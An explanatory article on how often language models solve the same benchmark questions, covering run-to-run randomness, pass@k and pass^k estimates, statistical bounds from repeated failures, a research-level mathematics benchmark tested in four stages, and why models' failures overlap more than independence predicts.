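# Benchmark questions that every language model solves or none does, and what they show about brittle capabilities

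## What it means for every model, or no model, to solve a question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text, have benchmarks in school mathematics, law, medicine, programming and many other subjects. The public usually sees only the percentage of correct answers, but that percentage is calculated from a record of which questions each model answered correctly. When several models take the same benchmark, the record often contains some questions that every model got right and some that none did.

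When every model solves a question, or none does, the result sometimes reflects what language models can or cannot do. But it can also occur for reasons that have little to do with ability, and the possible reasons are hard to tell apart without knowing how a question comes to count as solved.

### From a question to a mark

A benchmark might ask, "A tank holds 240 litres of water and drains at 15 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?" The benchmark stores this text with an answer key, "16 minutes". It also needs a grader, a procedure that compares a model's reply with the key and marks the reply right or wrong. For this question, the grader could be a few lines of code that look for the number 16. For a programming task, the grader typically runs tests on the model's code. When answers are written in free prose, evaluators often use a second language model to make the comparison,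 a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

A model's mark on a question depends on the question's text, the answer key and the grader, as well as on the model's reply. If the grader accepts only the digits "16", it marks "sixteen minutes" wrong. Every correct answer is also marked wrong if the key itself is wrong.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that cooperate on testing AI, calls a single question a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial" in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Much of the research literature calls the attempt a "run". The term "model" is also imprecise, because a benchmark tests a model in a particular setup: a prompt, a limit on how much reasoning the model may write out before answering, perhaps some tools, and a company whose computers run it. The Network warns that two providers can serve the same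 underlying model with materially different capabilities.

### Why one model can give two answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws tokens other than the most likely one. On the tank question, a model might almost always start by dividing 240 by 15 but occasionally start by multiplying them. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single unlikely draw near the start can change the final answer.

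A model's replies to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference is enough to change which one the software picks. Results for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, can also vary because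 of the tools and their timing.

A model has a success rate on each question, rather than simply having or lacking the answer. This rate is the probability that the model, in a given setup, answers the question correctly in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Evaluators can't observe a success rate directly, so they estimate it by running the model *k* times and dividing the number of correct runs, *c*, by *k*. With a single run, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, which is a crude summary of a rate that might be 0.3.

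### "Always" and "never"

Call the group of models that answer the same questions the panel. Each combination of a question, a model and a run then has a mark, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and three definitions follow:

- The always-solved set contains the questions whose marks are 1 for every model in the panel in every recorded run.
- The never-solved set contains the questions whose marks are 0 for every model in every recorded run.
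- Mixed questions are all the others. Their outcome depends on which model answers, on which run one looks at, or on both.

To say that a question is "always" or "never" solved is to make a claim about every model and every run. The runs are easy to overlook because so many records contain only one per model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write that most papers on agents score each task from a single attempt. Cost is one reason. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics for a proof-checking program, describes repeating every item as unusually expensive when each attempt is long. In a one-run record, "always solved" means only that every model got the question right once.

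In this invented example, three models, A, B and C, answer each of six questions five times. Each cell gives the number of correct answers.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | always-solved |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | mixed |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | mixed |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | mixed |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | mixed |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never-solved |
| Total (of 30) | 15 | 15 | 13 | |

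Only question 1 was solved in all fifteen runs, and only question 6 was solved in none. Question 2 misses the always-solved set because of one failed run, and question 5 misses the never-solved set because of one lucky success by model B. Question 3 is mixed because models A and C get opposite results, with one solving it in every run and the other in none.

If we keep only the first run, its result is certain wherever the table shows 5 or 0. Suppose that in the remaining cases model B happened to get questions 2 and 3 right and questions 4 and 5 wrong, and model C happened to get question 4 right. Question 2 then joins the always-solved set and question 5 joins the never-solved set, so both sets double in size although no model has changed. Each model scores three out of six. Models A and B have identical records, right on the first three questions and wrong on the last three, and those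 records don't show that model B's results vary between runs on four of the six.

Adding a weaker model, D, can change these sets. Suppose D solves question 1 in three of five runs, question 2 in one, and no other question. If all five runs count, the always-solved set is now empty, even though question 1 is no harder and models A, B and C answer it as dependably as before. The never-solved set still contains only question 6, because D doesn't solve it either. If only first runs count, and D's first run was right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, the sets are different again.

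| Record | Always-solved | Never-solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A–C, five runs | 1 | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Models A–C, first run only | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Models A–D, five runs | none | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Models A–D, first run only | 1 | 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |

A question leaves the always-solved set if any model fails it once, and leaves the never-solved set if any model solves it once, so adding runs or models can shrink either set but never enlarge it. A count such as "forty questions that no model solved" therefore means little without the number of models and how many times each one tried.

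### Equal scores, different questions

Models A and B each answered 15 of 30 attempts at six questions correctly, so a leaderboard would show them tied at 50%. Model A solves three of the questions every time and the other three never, while model B solves only one every time but five at least once. Evaluators summarize this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Someone who can easily check answers and try again may well prefer model B, but model A is the safer choice for work that nobody checks, provided the work resembles the three questions it solves.

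Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Their measure of outcome consistency computes (2*p* − 1)² for each question, where *p* is the observed success rate, and averages the results. A question contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the model succeeds exactly half the time. Model A scores 1 on this measure, and Model B scores about 0.47.

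Model B's behaviour on questions 2 to 5 is brittle, meaning that it changes between success and failure because of something that should not matter. One such cause is drawing the tokens again, and another is rewording the question without changing what it asks. Some researchers use the term only for changes caused by rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines brittleness as sensitivity to variants of a prompt that keep its meaning. In its test, a variant keeps the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost.

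The two causes can occur separately. A model might answer the tank question correctly in all five runs, then fail all five when the tank "loses 15 litres every minute". Its row in the table would look stable, and no number of repeats with the original wording would reveal the weakness. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into reliable, brittle and absent according to whether a model succeeds on all, some or none of several equivalent wordings. It notes that these labels hold only for the wordings tested, and the same is true of "always" and "never".

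### Rival explanations for a shared outcome

All three models failed question 6. It may require a skill that none of them has, in which case their success rates on it are zero or nearly zero. The question may also be defective. If it is the tank question, for example, its key might wrongly say 15 minutes, or its text might be missing the sentence that gives the rate of flow. A better model would then fail it too. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the cause is most often a broken task. This rule of thumb comes from people who build tests for working software agents, and it may not apply well to benchmarks whose writers sought questions at the edge of human expertise.

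All the models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the problem itself. The test machine may run out of memory, or safety filters may make every model decline to answer. The models may fail on one wording of a question but succeed on an equivalent one. Or the panel may leave out a model that could solve the question.

Successes also need checking. Every model may solve question 1 because they all have the skill reliably, in which case they should still succeed when the wording and numbers change. But if a multiple-choice version offered "16 minutes", "minus 4 minutes" and "900 years", a model could pick the right option without reading about the tank. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats such shortcuts as a general weakness of the format, since the model has only to tell a correct option from incorrect ones. The wording can also leak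 the answer, for instance by mentioning that the tank is still draining after 15 minutes and empty a minute later.

Prior exposure is harder to spot from the outside. Models train on text from the internet, where benchmarks circulate, and a model that has trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Evaluators call this contamination, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. A lax grader, or a solution file left where an agent can find it, can also make a model look more capable than it is.

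Finally, there may have been too few runs. A model that succeeds on a question one time in ten will fail five times in a row about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and a model that succeeds nine times in ten will get five straight successes equally often. This is the only one of these explanations that more runs can test directly. A hundred more runs would probably include a success from the one-in-ten model, but if the answer key wrongly gives 15 minutes, correct answers would still be marked wrong in every run.

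## Building the sets by asking each model many times

To find the questions that models always or never solve, evaluators put every question to every model repeatedly while keeping the conditions fixed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, did this for office work. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task, which comes to more than 180,000 runs. The procedure has five steps:

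1. Fix the setup. The evaluators choose the panel and settle the prompt, temperature, tools, token limit and time limit for every model. They also decide what to do when a run crashes. Li and colleagues capped most models' replies at 4,096 tokens and waited up to 600 seconds for each one.
2. Run each question *n* times per model, always from a clean start. An agent that finds a booking already changed by an earlier run faces a different task, so Li and colleagues reset the database every time.
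3. Grade every run in the same way. In Thinkingbox-Bench, software compares the final database with the expected one and fails the run if any change is missing, wrong or superfluous.
4. Count the successes, *c*, for each model on each question.
5. Intersect the results across the panel. The always-solved set needs *c* = *n* for every model, and the never-solved set needs *c* = 0.

The fourth step already shows a good deal. These are the counts for four of the 18 models:

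| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in 0 of 20 runs | Tasks solved in 1–19 | Tasks solved in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 274 | 233 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. Kimi-K3 failed all 20 runs on only 31 tasks, so the never-solved set that the fifth step produces for the whole panel has at most 31 tasks. Four of the 18 models, including Grok-4.3, had no task that they solved in all 20 runs, so the always-solved set is empty.

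Repeated runs in Thinkingbox-Bench don't pose exactly the same question, because another language model plays the customer and its phrasing varies from run to run. The success rate therefore averages over differences in the customer's phrasing as well as the agent's own randomness.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators often want to know what would happen with fewer runs than they recorded. If they ran a question five times, how likely is a success within two? *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard estimate of pass@k (at least one success). *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (success every time) and gave the matching estimate. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For one question with *c* successes in *n* runs,

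pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its questions.

Suppose a model solves a question in two of five runs, and *k* is 2. The five runs make ten possible pairs. Three of the pairs contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and pass^2 is 1/10 = 0.1.

Skipping the counting and treating the observed rate, 2/5, as the true one gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for pass@2, which is too low, and 0.4² = 0.16 for pass^2, which is too high. This shortcut in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can pair a run with itself, and the two results in such a pair always agree. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that the error in pass@k doesn't fully disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

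Li and colleagues use the shortcut for pass^k anyway, noting that the exact estimate is zero for any question with fewer than *k* successes and so does little to distinguish models on hard tasks. But the shortcut makes a model look more reliable than it was in the actual runs. GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, or 25.2%, while the shortcut puts its pass^20 at 30.6%. A task that it solved in 19 of the 20 runs adds nothing to the first figure, but it adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a task, to the second.

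Models A and B tied at 50% in the invented table of six questions. Model A's pass@2 and pass^2 are both 0.5, while model B's are 0.67 and 0.33. The gap between the two measures comes entirely from questions that a model solves on some attempts but not others.

When *k* equals *n*, pass^k is the share of questions that the model solved every time, and 1 − pass@k is the share that it never solved. For example, in one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 banking tasks with eight runs each, a Gemini model failed six tasks in every run and solved the other 19 in some runs but not all, so its pass@8 was 76% and its pass^8 was zero.

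These measures describe one model at a time, so they can't give the sets for a panel. Two models that each have a pass^20 of 10% might solve the same questions on every attempt, or entirely different ones. Finding the intersection requires each model's success counts for each question, which many papers don't publish.

### What a streak of failures or successes can establish

If a model's success rate on a question is *p*, it fails *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we rule out every *p* that makes such a streak less than 5% likely, the largest remaining success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), called the 95% upper bound. The same reasoning gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*) when the model succeeds on all *n* runs.

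| Runs | After no successes, the success rate could be as high as | After no failures, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 132 | 2.2% | 97.8% |

For more than about 20 runs, the upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so halving it takes twice as many runs, and no number of runs brings it to zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that evaluators usually calculate the uncertainty of a success rate from the observed rate, with a formula that gives exactly zero at 0% or 100%. The usual error bar is therefore least informative for the questions whose results look most certain.

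A bound of 14% may be too loose for a benchmark with many questions, because some that the model can occasionally solve can appear never-solved by chance. A model that solves a question 5% of the time misses it in all 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a benchmark with a hundred such questions, around 36 would appear never-solved after 20 runs.

One way to check for this is to rerun the apparently never-solved questions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, reports such reruns. Its baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The paper treats these seven as tasks the unmodified agent would have solved with more tries, noting that an agent with a one-in-ten success rate fails eight times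 in a row 43% of the time.

The same data suggest that the agent's success rate on most of the 83 tasks was far below one in ten. At a rate of one in ten, the 664 extra runs would have produced about 66 successes, but they produced 10. Pooling questions gives a much better estimate of a group's typical success rate than any one question's streak can, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining 76 tasks the agent could eventually solve.

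In a single run, a problem that a model rarely solves can look the same as one it never solves. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model called R1-1.5B did arithmetic in base 7, where the digits go only up to 6. It got 8% of additions with three-digit numbers right on one attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. On multiplications with seven or more digits, it solved none, even with 32 attempts. Testing the model only once on each problem would have missed that it could solve nearly all the additions.

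All of these calculations assume that runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) works out what changes when runs share a hidden condition. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time when its search tool works and 10% of the time when the tool is down, with the tool down half the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the chance that 20 independent runs all fail is about one in a million. But if the evaluators make all 20 runs within the same hour, that chance rises to about 6%, because the tool may be down for the whole hour. Long streaks of success become more common for the same reason. Shared conditions therefore inflate both sets, and spreading the runs over different days is an easy precaution.

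### Why guessing empties the never-solved set

A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. It misses the answer in all of five runs with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%, and in all of 20 runs with probability 0.3%. If it guessed on a thousand questions, roughly 237 would remain never-solved after five runs and three after 20. With several models guessing, that number would fall even faster. Guessing has little effect on the always-solved set, since a guesser gets ten out of ten on only about one question in a million.

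*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k results because, with enough samples over a few options, the curve measures how well random guesses cover those options. Never-solved sets are therefore more informative for questions with open-ended answers, such as a number or a working program.

Some wrong answers are consistent, though. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called a model "sure" of its answer if it chose the same option at least nine times. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 0.3 was sure on 98% of the questions, and on 18% it was sure and wrong. Asking again would remove few of those questions from a never-solved set, because the model keeps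 making the same mistake. At temperature 1, the much weaker Llama 3 8B was sure and wrong on only 1% of the questions, although it got fewer than half of the answers right. Its errors were scattered, so more runs would probably turn up a correct answer to most questions, which means that an erratic model can have a small never-solved set without being good.

### How much results vary between runs

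The number after each Llama model's name is its parameter count in billions. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough guide to its size. Pinhanez and colleagues found that small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically gave consistent answers to 50–80% of questions at low temperatures. Three medium-sized models gave consistent answers to 87–99% of MMLU-Redux questions across all the temperatures tested.

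Most of this variation did not show up in the average scores. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. Its overall score varied by a few tenths of a percentage point between runs. On a large benchmark, gains on some questions cancel out losses on others, so a model can get different questions right in each run and still keep a steady score.

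Pinhanez and colleagues equate "sure" with a success rate of 99%, but passing their test doesn't show that a model's rate is that high. A model that chooses an option 99% of the time will nearly always pass, but by the same reasoning as for unbroken streaks, nine matching answers out of ten are compatible with a rate as low as 61%. They also had the models name a letter without reasoning first, which isn't how people use most current models.

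Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) let four models reason before answering and ran each question 50 times. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the success rates clustered near 0 and 1. On three harder benchmarks they spread across the whole range, so a model often got the same question right on some runs and wrong on others. The largest model was the most stable, which fits what Pinhanez and colleagues saw with model size, although all four models are now old.

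For recent agents, the type of task matters at least as much. *GameLogicBench* (2026) had coding agents implement the rules of video games and gave three of them three runs at each task. Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once but only 27.8% in all three runs. The gap between these two shares ranged from 26 to 36 percentage points across the three agents. *AutoformBench*, the benchmark of computer-checked proofs, found hardly any gap. Each of two models got the same result in all three runs on 69 of 72 tasks, and three runs together solved only one task more than the best single run.

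A likely explanation is that *AutoformBench* lets an agent check its proof with the same software that the grader uses, and then revise it. One run may therefore include dozens of failed attempts that the results don't record. An agent with less feedback has to submit its answer without knowing whether it is right. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs at each of 500 programming tasks and complain that papers too rarely report how many runs a score is based on. The contrast between these two benchmarks suggests that no standard number of runs would be enough. This comparison also applies only to resampling, since every run in these studies keeps the task's wording the same.

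### The Leipzig benchmark

In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) tested models in four stages on a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote the questions in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Each question has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, that should be practically impossible to guess.

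| Stage | Date (2026) | Models | Runs per question | Solved by the best model | Unsolved in this stage | Unsolved in any stage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 4 | 1 |

Stage 1 used five leading models of the time and their predecessors. Stage 2 used three of the five (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7). Stage 3 used two systems that reason for much longer, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think. Stage 4 used seven newer models, two of which were also tested in a more intensive mode that counts as a separate entry.

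The number of unsolved questions in the last column falls from 41 to 16 to 2 to 1, but Stump and colleagues warn that the stages aren't directly comparable, because they differ in the models, the number of attempts, and the access to the internet and code execution. The first drop came from more attempts rather than better models. All three models in Stage 2 had already taken part in Stage 1, and they solved 25 more questions when given 20 attempts at each.

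The sets for a panel with many runs also become visible in Stage 2. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model solved a given number of times.

| Successes in 20 runs | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 60 | 56 |
| 1–4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 5–9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10–14 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 15–19 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All 20 | 27 | 5 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had only one question that it solved in all 20 runs, so the three models share at most one always-solved question. They share 20 never-solved questions. GPT-5.5 never solved 25, so the two weaker models, with 40 runs between them, solved only five of the questions that it never did. Each of the 20 shared questions went unsolved in all 60 runs, so by the formula above, the three models' average success rate on each one is probably below 5%.

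The imbalance between 20 and at most one is partly a result of how the questions were selected. When a mathematician proposed a question, five models each tried it once, and the organisers accepted it only if no more than three answered correctly, which excluded the easiest questions. Many contributors also revised their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed. A benchmark built this way will have a small always-solved set for the models of its time, whatever those models can do elsewhere.

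Such a filter can also make the models look slightly worse than they are. It uses a single run, so it favours questions on which the models happened to be unlucky, and they should on average do better in a second run. All three models did better in Stage 2. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in Stage 1 but was right in 52% of its Stage 2 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 15 to 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13 to 15%. An outside company carried out the Stage 2 runs, so differences in setup may account for some of the change.

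Many of the questions Claude Opus 4.7 solved were ones it rarely got right. It was right in 15% of its runs but solved 44 questions at least once, 19 of them in at most three of 20 runs. With only one run per question, most of those 19 would have counted as failures.

Stage 4 also shows that, as Stump and colleagues put it, a single strong attempt does not replace many weak ones. The newer models were far stronger, and the best solved 91 questions in one attempt, but all nine entries failed on the same four questions. Models in earlier stages had solved three of those four, including two solved in Stage 2 by weaker models that had 20 attempts each. All nine entries solved 31 questions, but each did so only once, and some of this agreement would arise by chance.

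The drop from two unsolved questions to one is also hard to interpret because the questions, though not their answers, had been public since June, before any Stage 4 model came out. Many questions also draw on papers that have since appeared or soon will. Stump and colleagues expect future models to do better for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and say this may already have begun.

### How tools and limits change the sets

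A run without an answer normally counts as a failure. Such runs were common in Stage 2 of the Leipzig benchmark, where GPT-5.5 produced an answer in 69% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%.

| Model (2,000 runs each) | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,043 | 346 | 611 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 406 | 426 | 1,168 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 294 | 1,012 | 694 |

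Almost two thirds of GPT-5.5's failures and nearly three quarters of Gemini's were missing answers. When they answered, Gemini was right about half the time and Claude less than a quarter of the time, but their never-solved sets are similar in size. Claude's failures were mostly wrong answers. Many of Gemini's may have been caused by limits on time and tokens, and higher limits might have moved some of its 60 never-solved questions to the mixed group.

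Scores also depend on how evaluators handle missing answers. In Stage 1, the organisers reran a model up to three times after an error or timeout before recording a failure. In Stage 3, they reran GPT-5.5 Pro whenever it gave no answer, and ended up with 300 answers from 300 runs. They didn't do this for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, which gave no answer in 50 of its 300 runs. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 questions and Deep Think solved 56, but part of that difference comes from the extra tries.

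Access to tools can raise or lower a model's score. The organisers switched off code execution for Stage 1 because, in earlier trials, models with access to it had resorted to brute-force calculation, run out of time and done worse overall. By Stage 4, code execution seemed to help. With web search but no code interpreter, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions and gave no answer to 16, often because it used up its token budget on repeated searches. With a code interpreter and a higher effort setting, it answered every question and solved 90. Because the effort setting also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter. Even so, changing only the setup raised the same model's score by 22 questions, about the gap between many models and their successors.

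A single entry tested under poor conditions can also shrink the always-solved set. Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in Stage 4 without code execution because its interpreter kept exceeding the provider's limit on tool calls. It gave no answer to 41 questions, even with a second attempt, and solved 41 others. The always-solved set for the nine entries could therefore have no more than 41 questions, although every other entry solved at least 75.

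*AutoformBench* tested the effect of tools more directly. On 230 of its tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 as an agent that could check and revise its proofs, but only 6 when it had to write the whole proof in one reply without tools. Removing a single tool from the agent often made little difference, because the tools could substitute for one another. On the smaller panel of 72 tasks, Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools, 45 without the tool for testing fragments of a proof, and 39 without the tool for building the whole project. With neither of those two tools, it solved only 4.

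Length limits have comparably large effects. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, and the test software in *AutoformBench* lets an agent continue past this limit by summarising its work so far. Of the 341 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 before first reaching the limit and 180 by the end. GPT-6 Astra solved 281, all before reaching the limit. If the software had stopped agents at the limit, DeepSeek would have failed 101 of the tasks it solved, and Astra's results would have been the same.

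A model can also get similar totals in two reasonable setups while solving different sets of questions. *AutoformBench* ran Claude Opus 5 with the same budget in the benchmark's own test software and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model solved 211 tasks in the first and 218 in the second, but 33 tasks had different outcomes. It solved 20 of these only in Claude Code, and for 18 of the 20 it took the same mathematical approach in both setups but stopped too early in the benchmark's software. Because each setup was run only once, some of the 33 differences may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

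Some failures have causes other than limits. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the time limit stopped the agent in only 0.4% of the unsuccessful runs on one machine, while in 93% the agent submitted code that failed the tests. More time would have helped very little. Evaluators can tell these failures from those caused by limits only if they record why each run failed, rather than just a 0.

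## How large the sets would be by chance

Some questions would fall in the always-solved and never-solved sets by chance, even if the models' results were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and their results are independent, meaning that one model's success on a question doesn't change the probability that the other succeeds. On average, both would solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For a larger panel of independent models with one run each, the expected always-solved share is the product of the models' accuracies, and the expected never-solved share is the product of their error rates.

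The last stage of the Leipzig benchmark is a good test because nine entries each attempted the same 100 mathematics questions once. They solved 91, 91, 90, 88, 86, 85, 79, 75 and 41 of them. If each entry's correct answers were spread at random over the questions, independently of the other entries, the probability that all nine solved a given question would be the product of their accuracies, 0.116, which gives an expected 12 or so questions out of 100. The probability that all nine failed it would be the product of their error rates, 0.00000006, which gives an expected 0.000006 questions.

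| | Expected if independent | Observed | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-solved questions | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| Never-solved questions | 0.000006 | 4 | 9 |

The last column comes from the weakest entry, which solved 41 questions, and the two strongest, which failed 9 each.

Both sets are much larger than they would be if the entries were independent. Under independence, the always-solved set would usually contain between 6 and 18 questions. The mismatch is far greater for the never-solved set, since it would take about 160,000 benchmarks of this size to produce one question that all nine models failed.

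The expected size of the always-solved set depends heavily on the weakest entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ran without code execution. Leaving it out raises the expected size from 12 questions to 28. The expected size of the never-solved set stays close to zero either way.

Stump and colleagues also counted the questions that each pair of entries both solved, and the number that both failed follows from those counts. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro failed 9 questions and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 21. If their failures were independent, they would share about two, but they share eight, even though different companies developed them. GPT-6 Astra and its Pro mode share six failures, compared with one expected by chance. These numbers are small, but they suggest that overlapping failures aren't limited to closely related models.

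### What varying difficulty does

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that some questions are harder than others. If every model has the same probability θ (theta) of failing a particular question, and the models' results on that question are independent, then all *m* models fail it with probability θᵐ. The benchmark's all-wrong rate, β (beta), is the average of θᵐ over its questions, and the always-solved share is the average of (1 − θ)ᵐ.

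The average of θᵐ is at least as large as the *m*th power of the average θ, and the two are equal only if θ is the same on every question. With two models, the difference is the variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs from question to question.

The example of ten models that each score 80% shows most clearly how much this matters. The table compares three benchmarks on which they could get that score.

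| Failure probability θ | Two particular models both fail | All ten succeed | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every question | 4% | 10.7% | 0.00001% |
| 0.05 on four fifths of questions, 0.8 on the rest | 13% | 47.9% | 2.1% |
| 0 on four fifths of questions, 1 on the rest | 20% | 80% | 20% |

On the last benchmark, every question is either trivial or impossible, so all ten models solve the same four fifths of the questions and none are mixed. Testing one model there would tell us as much as testing all ten. On the benchmark where all questions are equally difficult, almost nine tenths are mixed. The models' average scores are the same on all three benchmarks.

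Sets larger than independence predicts are therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, and on a real benchmark it would be more surprising if the models were independent. Ordinary differences in difficulty are enough to make the sets larger, so their size doesn't show that the models learned from one another or from the same data.

Enlarging the panel helps separate hard questions from impossible ones. With 20 models instead of ten, the never-solved share falls from 2.1% to 0.2% on the middle benchmark but stays at 20% on the last. As the panel grows, β falls towards the share of questions on which θ is exactly 1. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one model, with θ as that model's failure rate.

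Real models don't all have the same θ on a question. If broadly the same questions are harder for both stronger and weaker models, their failures still overlap more than chance predicts. But differences in specialisation reduce the overlap. If one model failed only on algebra and another only on topology, they would never fail on the same question, so they would share fewer failures than if their failures were independent.

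### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. One proposal, N-version programming, was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and use the answer most of them give. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, any given pair of versions would both fail on one input in a million.

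In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why using separate teams doesn't guarantee that their programs fail independently. They defined θ as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They proved that programs by randomly chosen programmers fail independently only if θ is the same on essentially every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

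They illustrated the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. Neither coin affects the other, and the probability is higher only because both are under the same condition, as two models are when they answer the same question.

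Even a small overlap can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the others causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion then takes 17 versions, while a calculation that assumes independent failures gives five.

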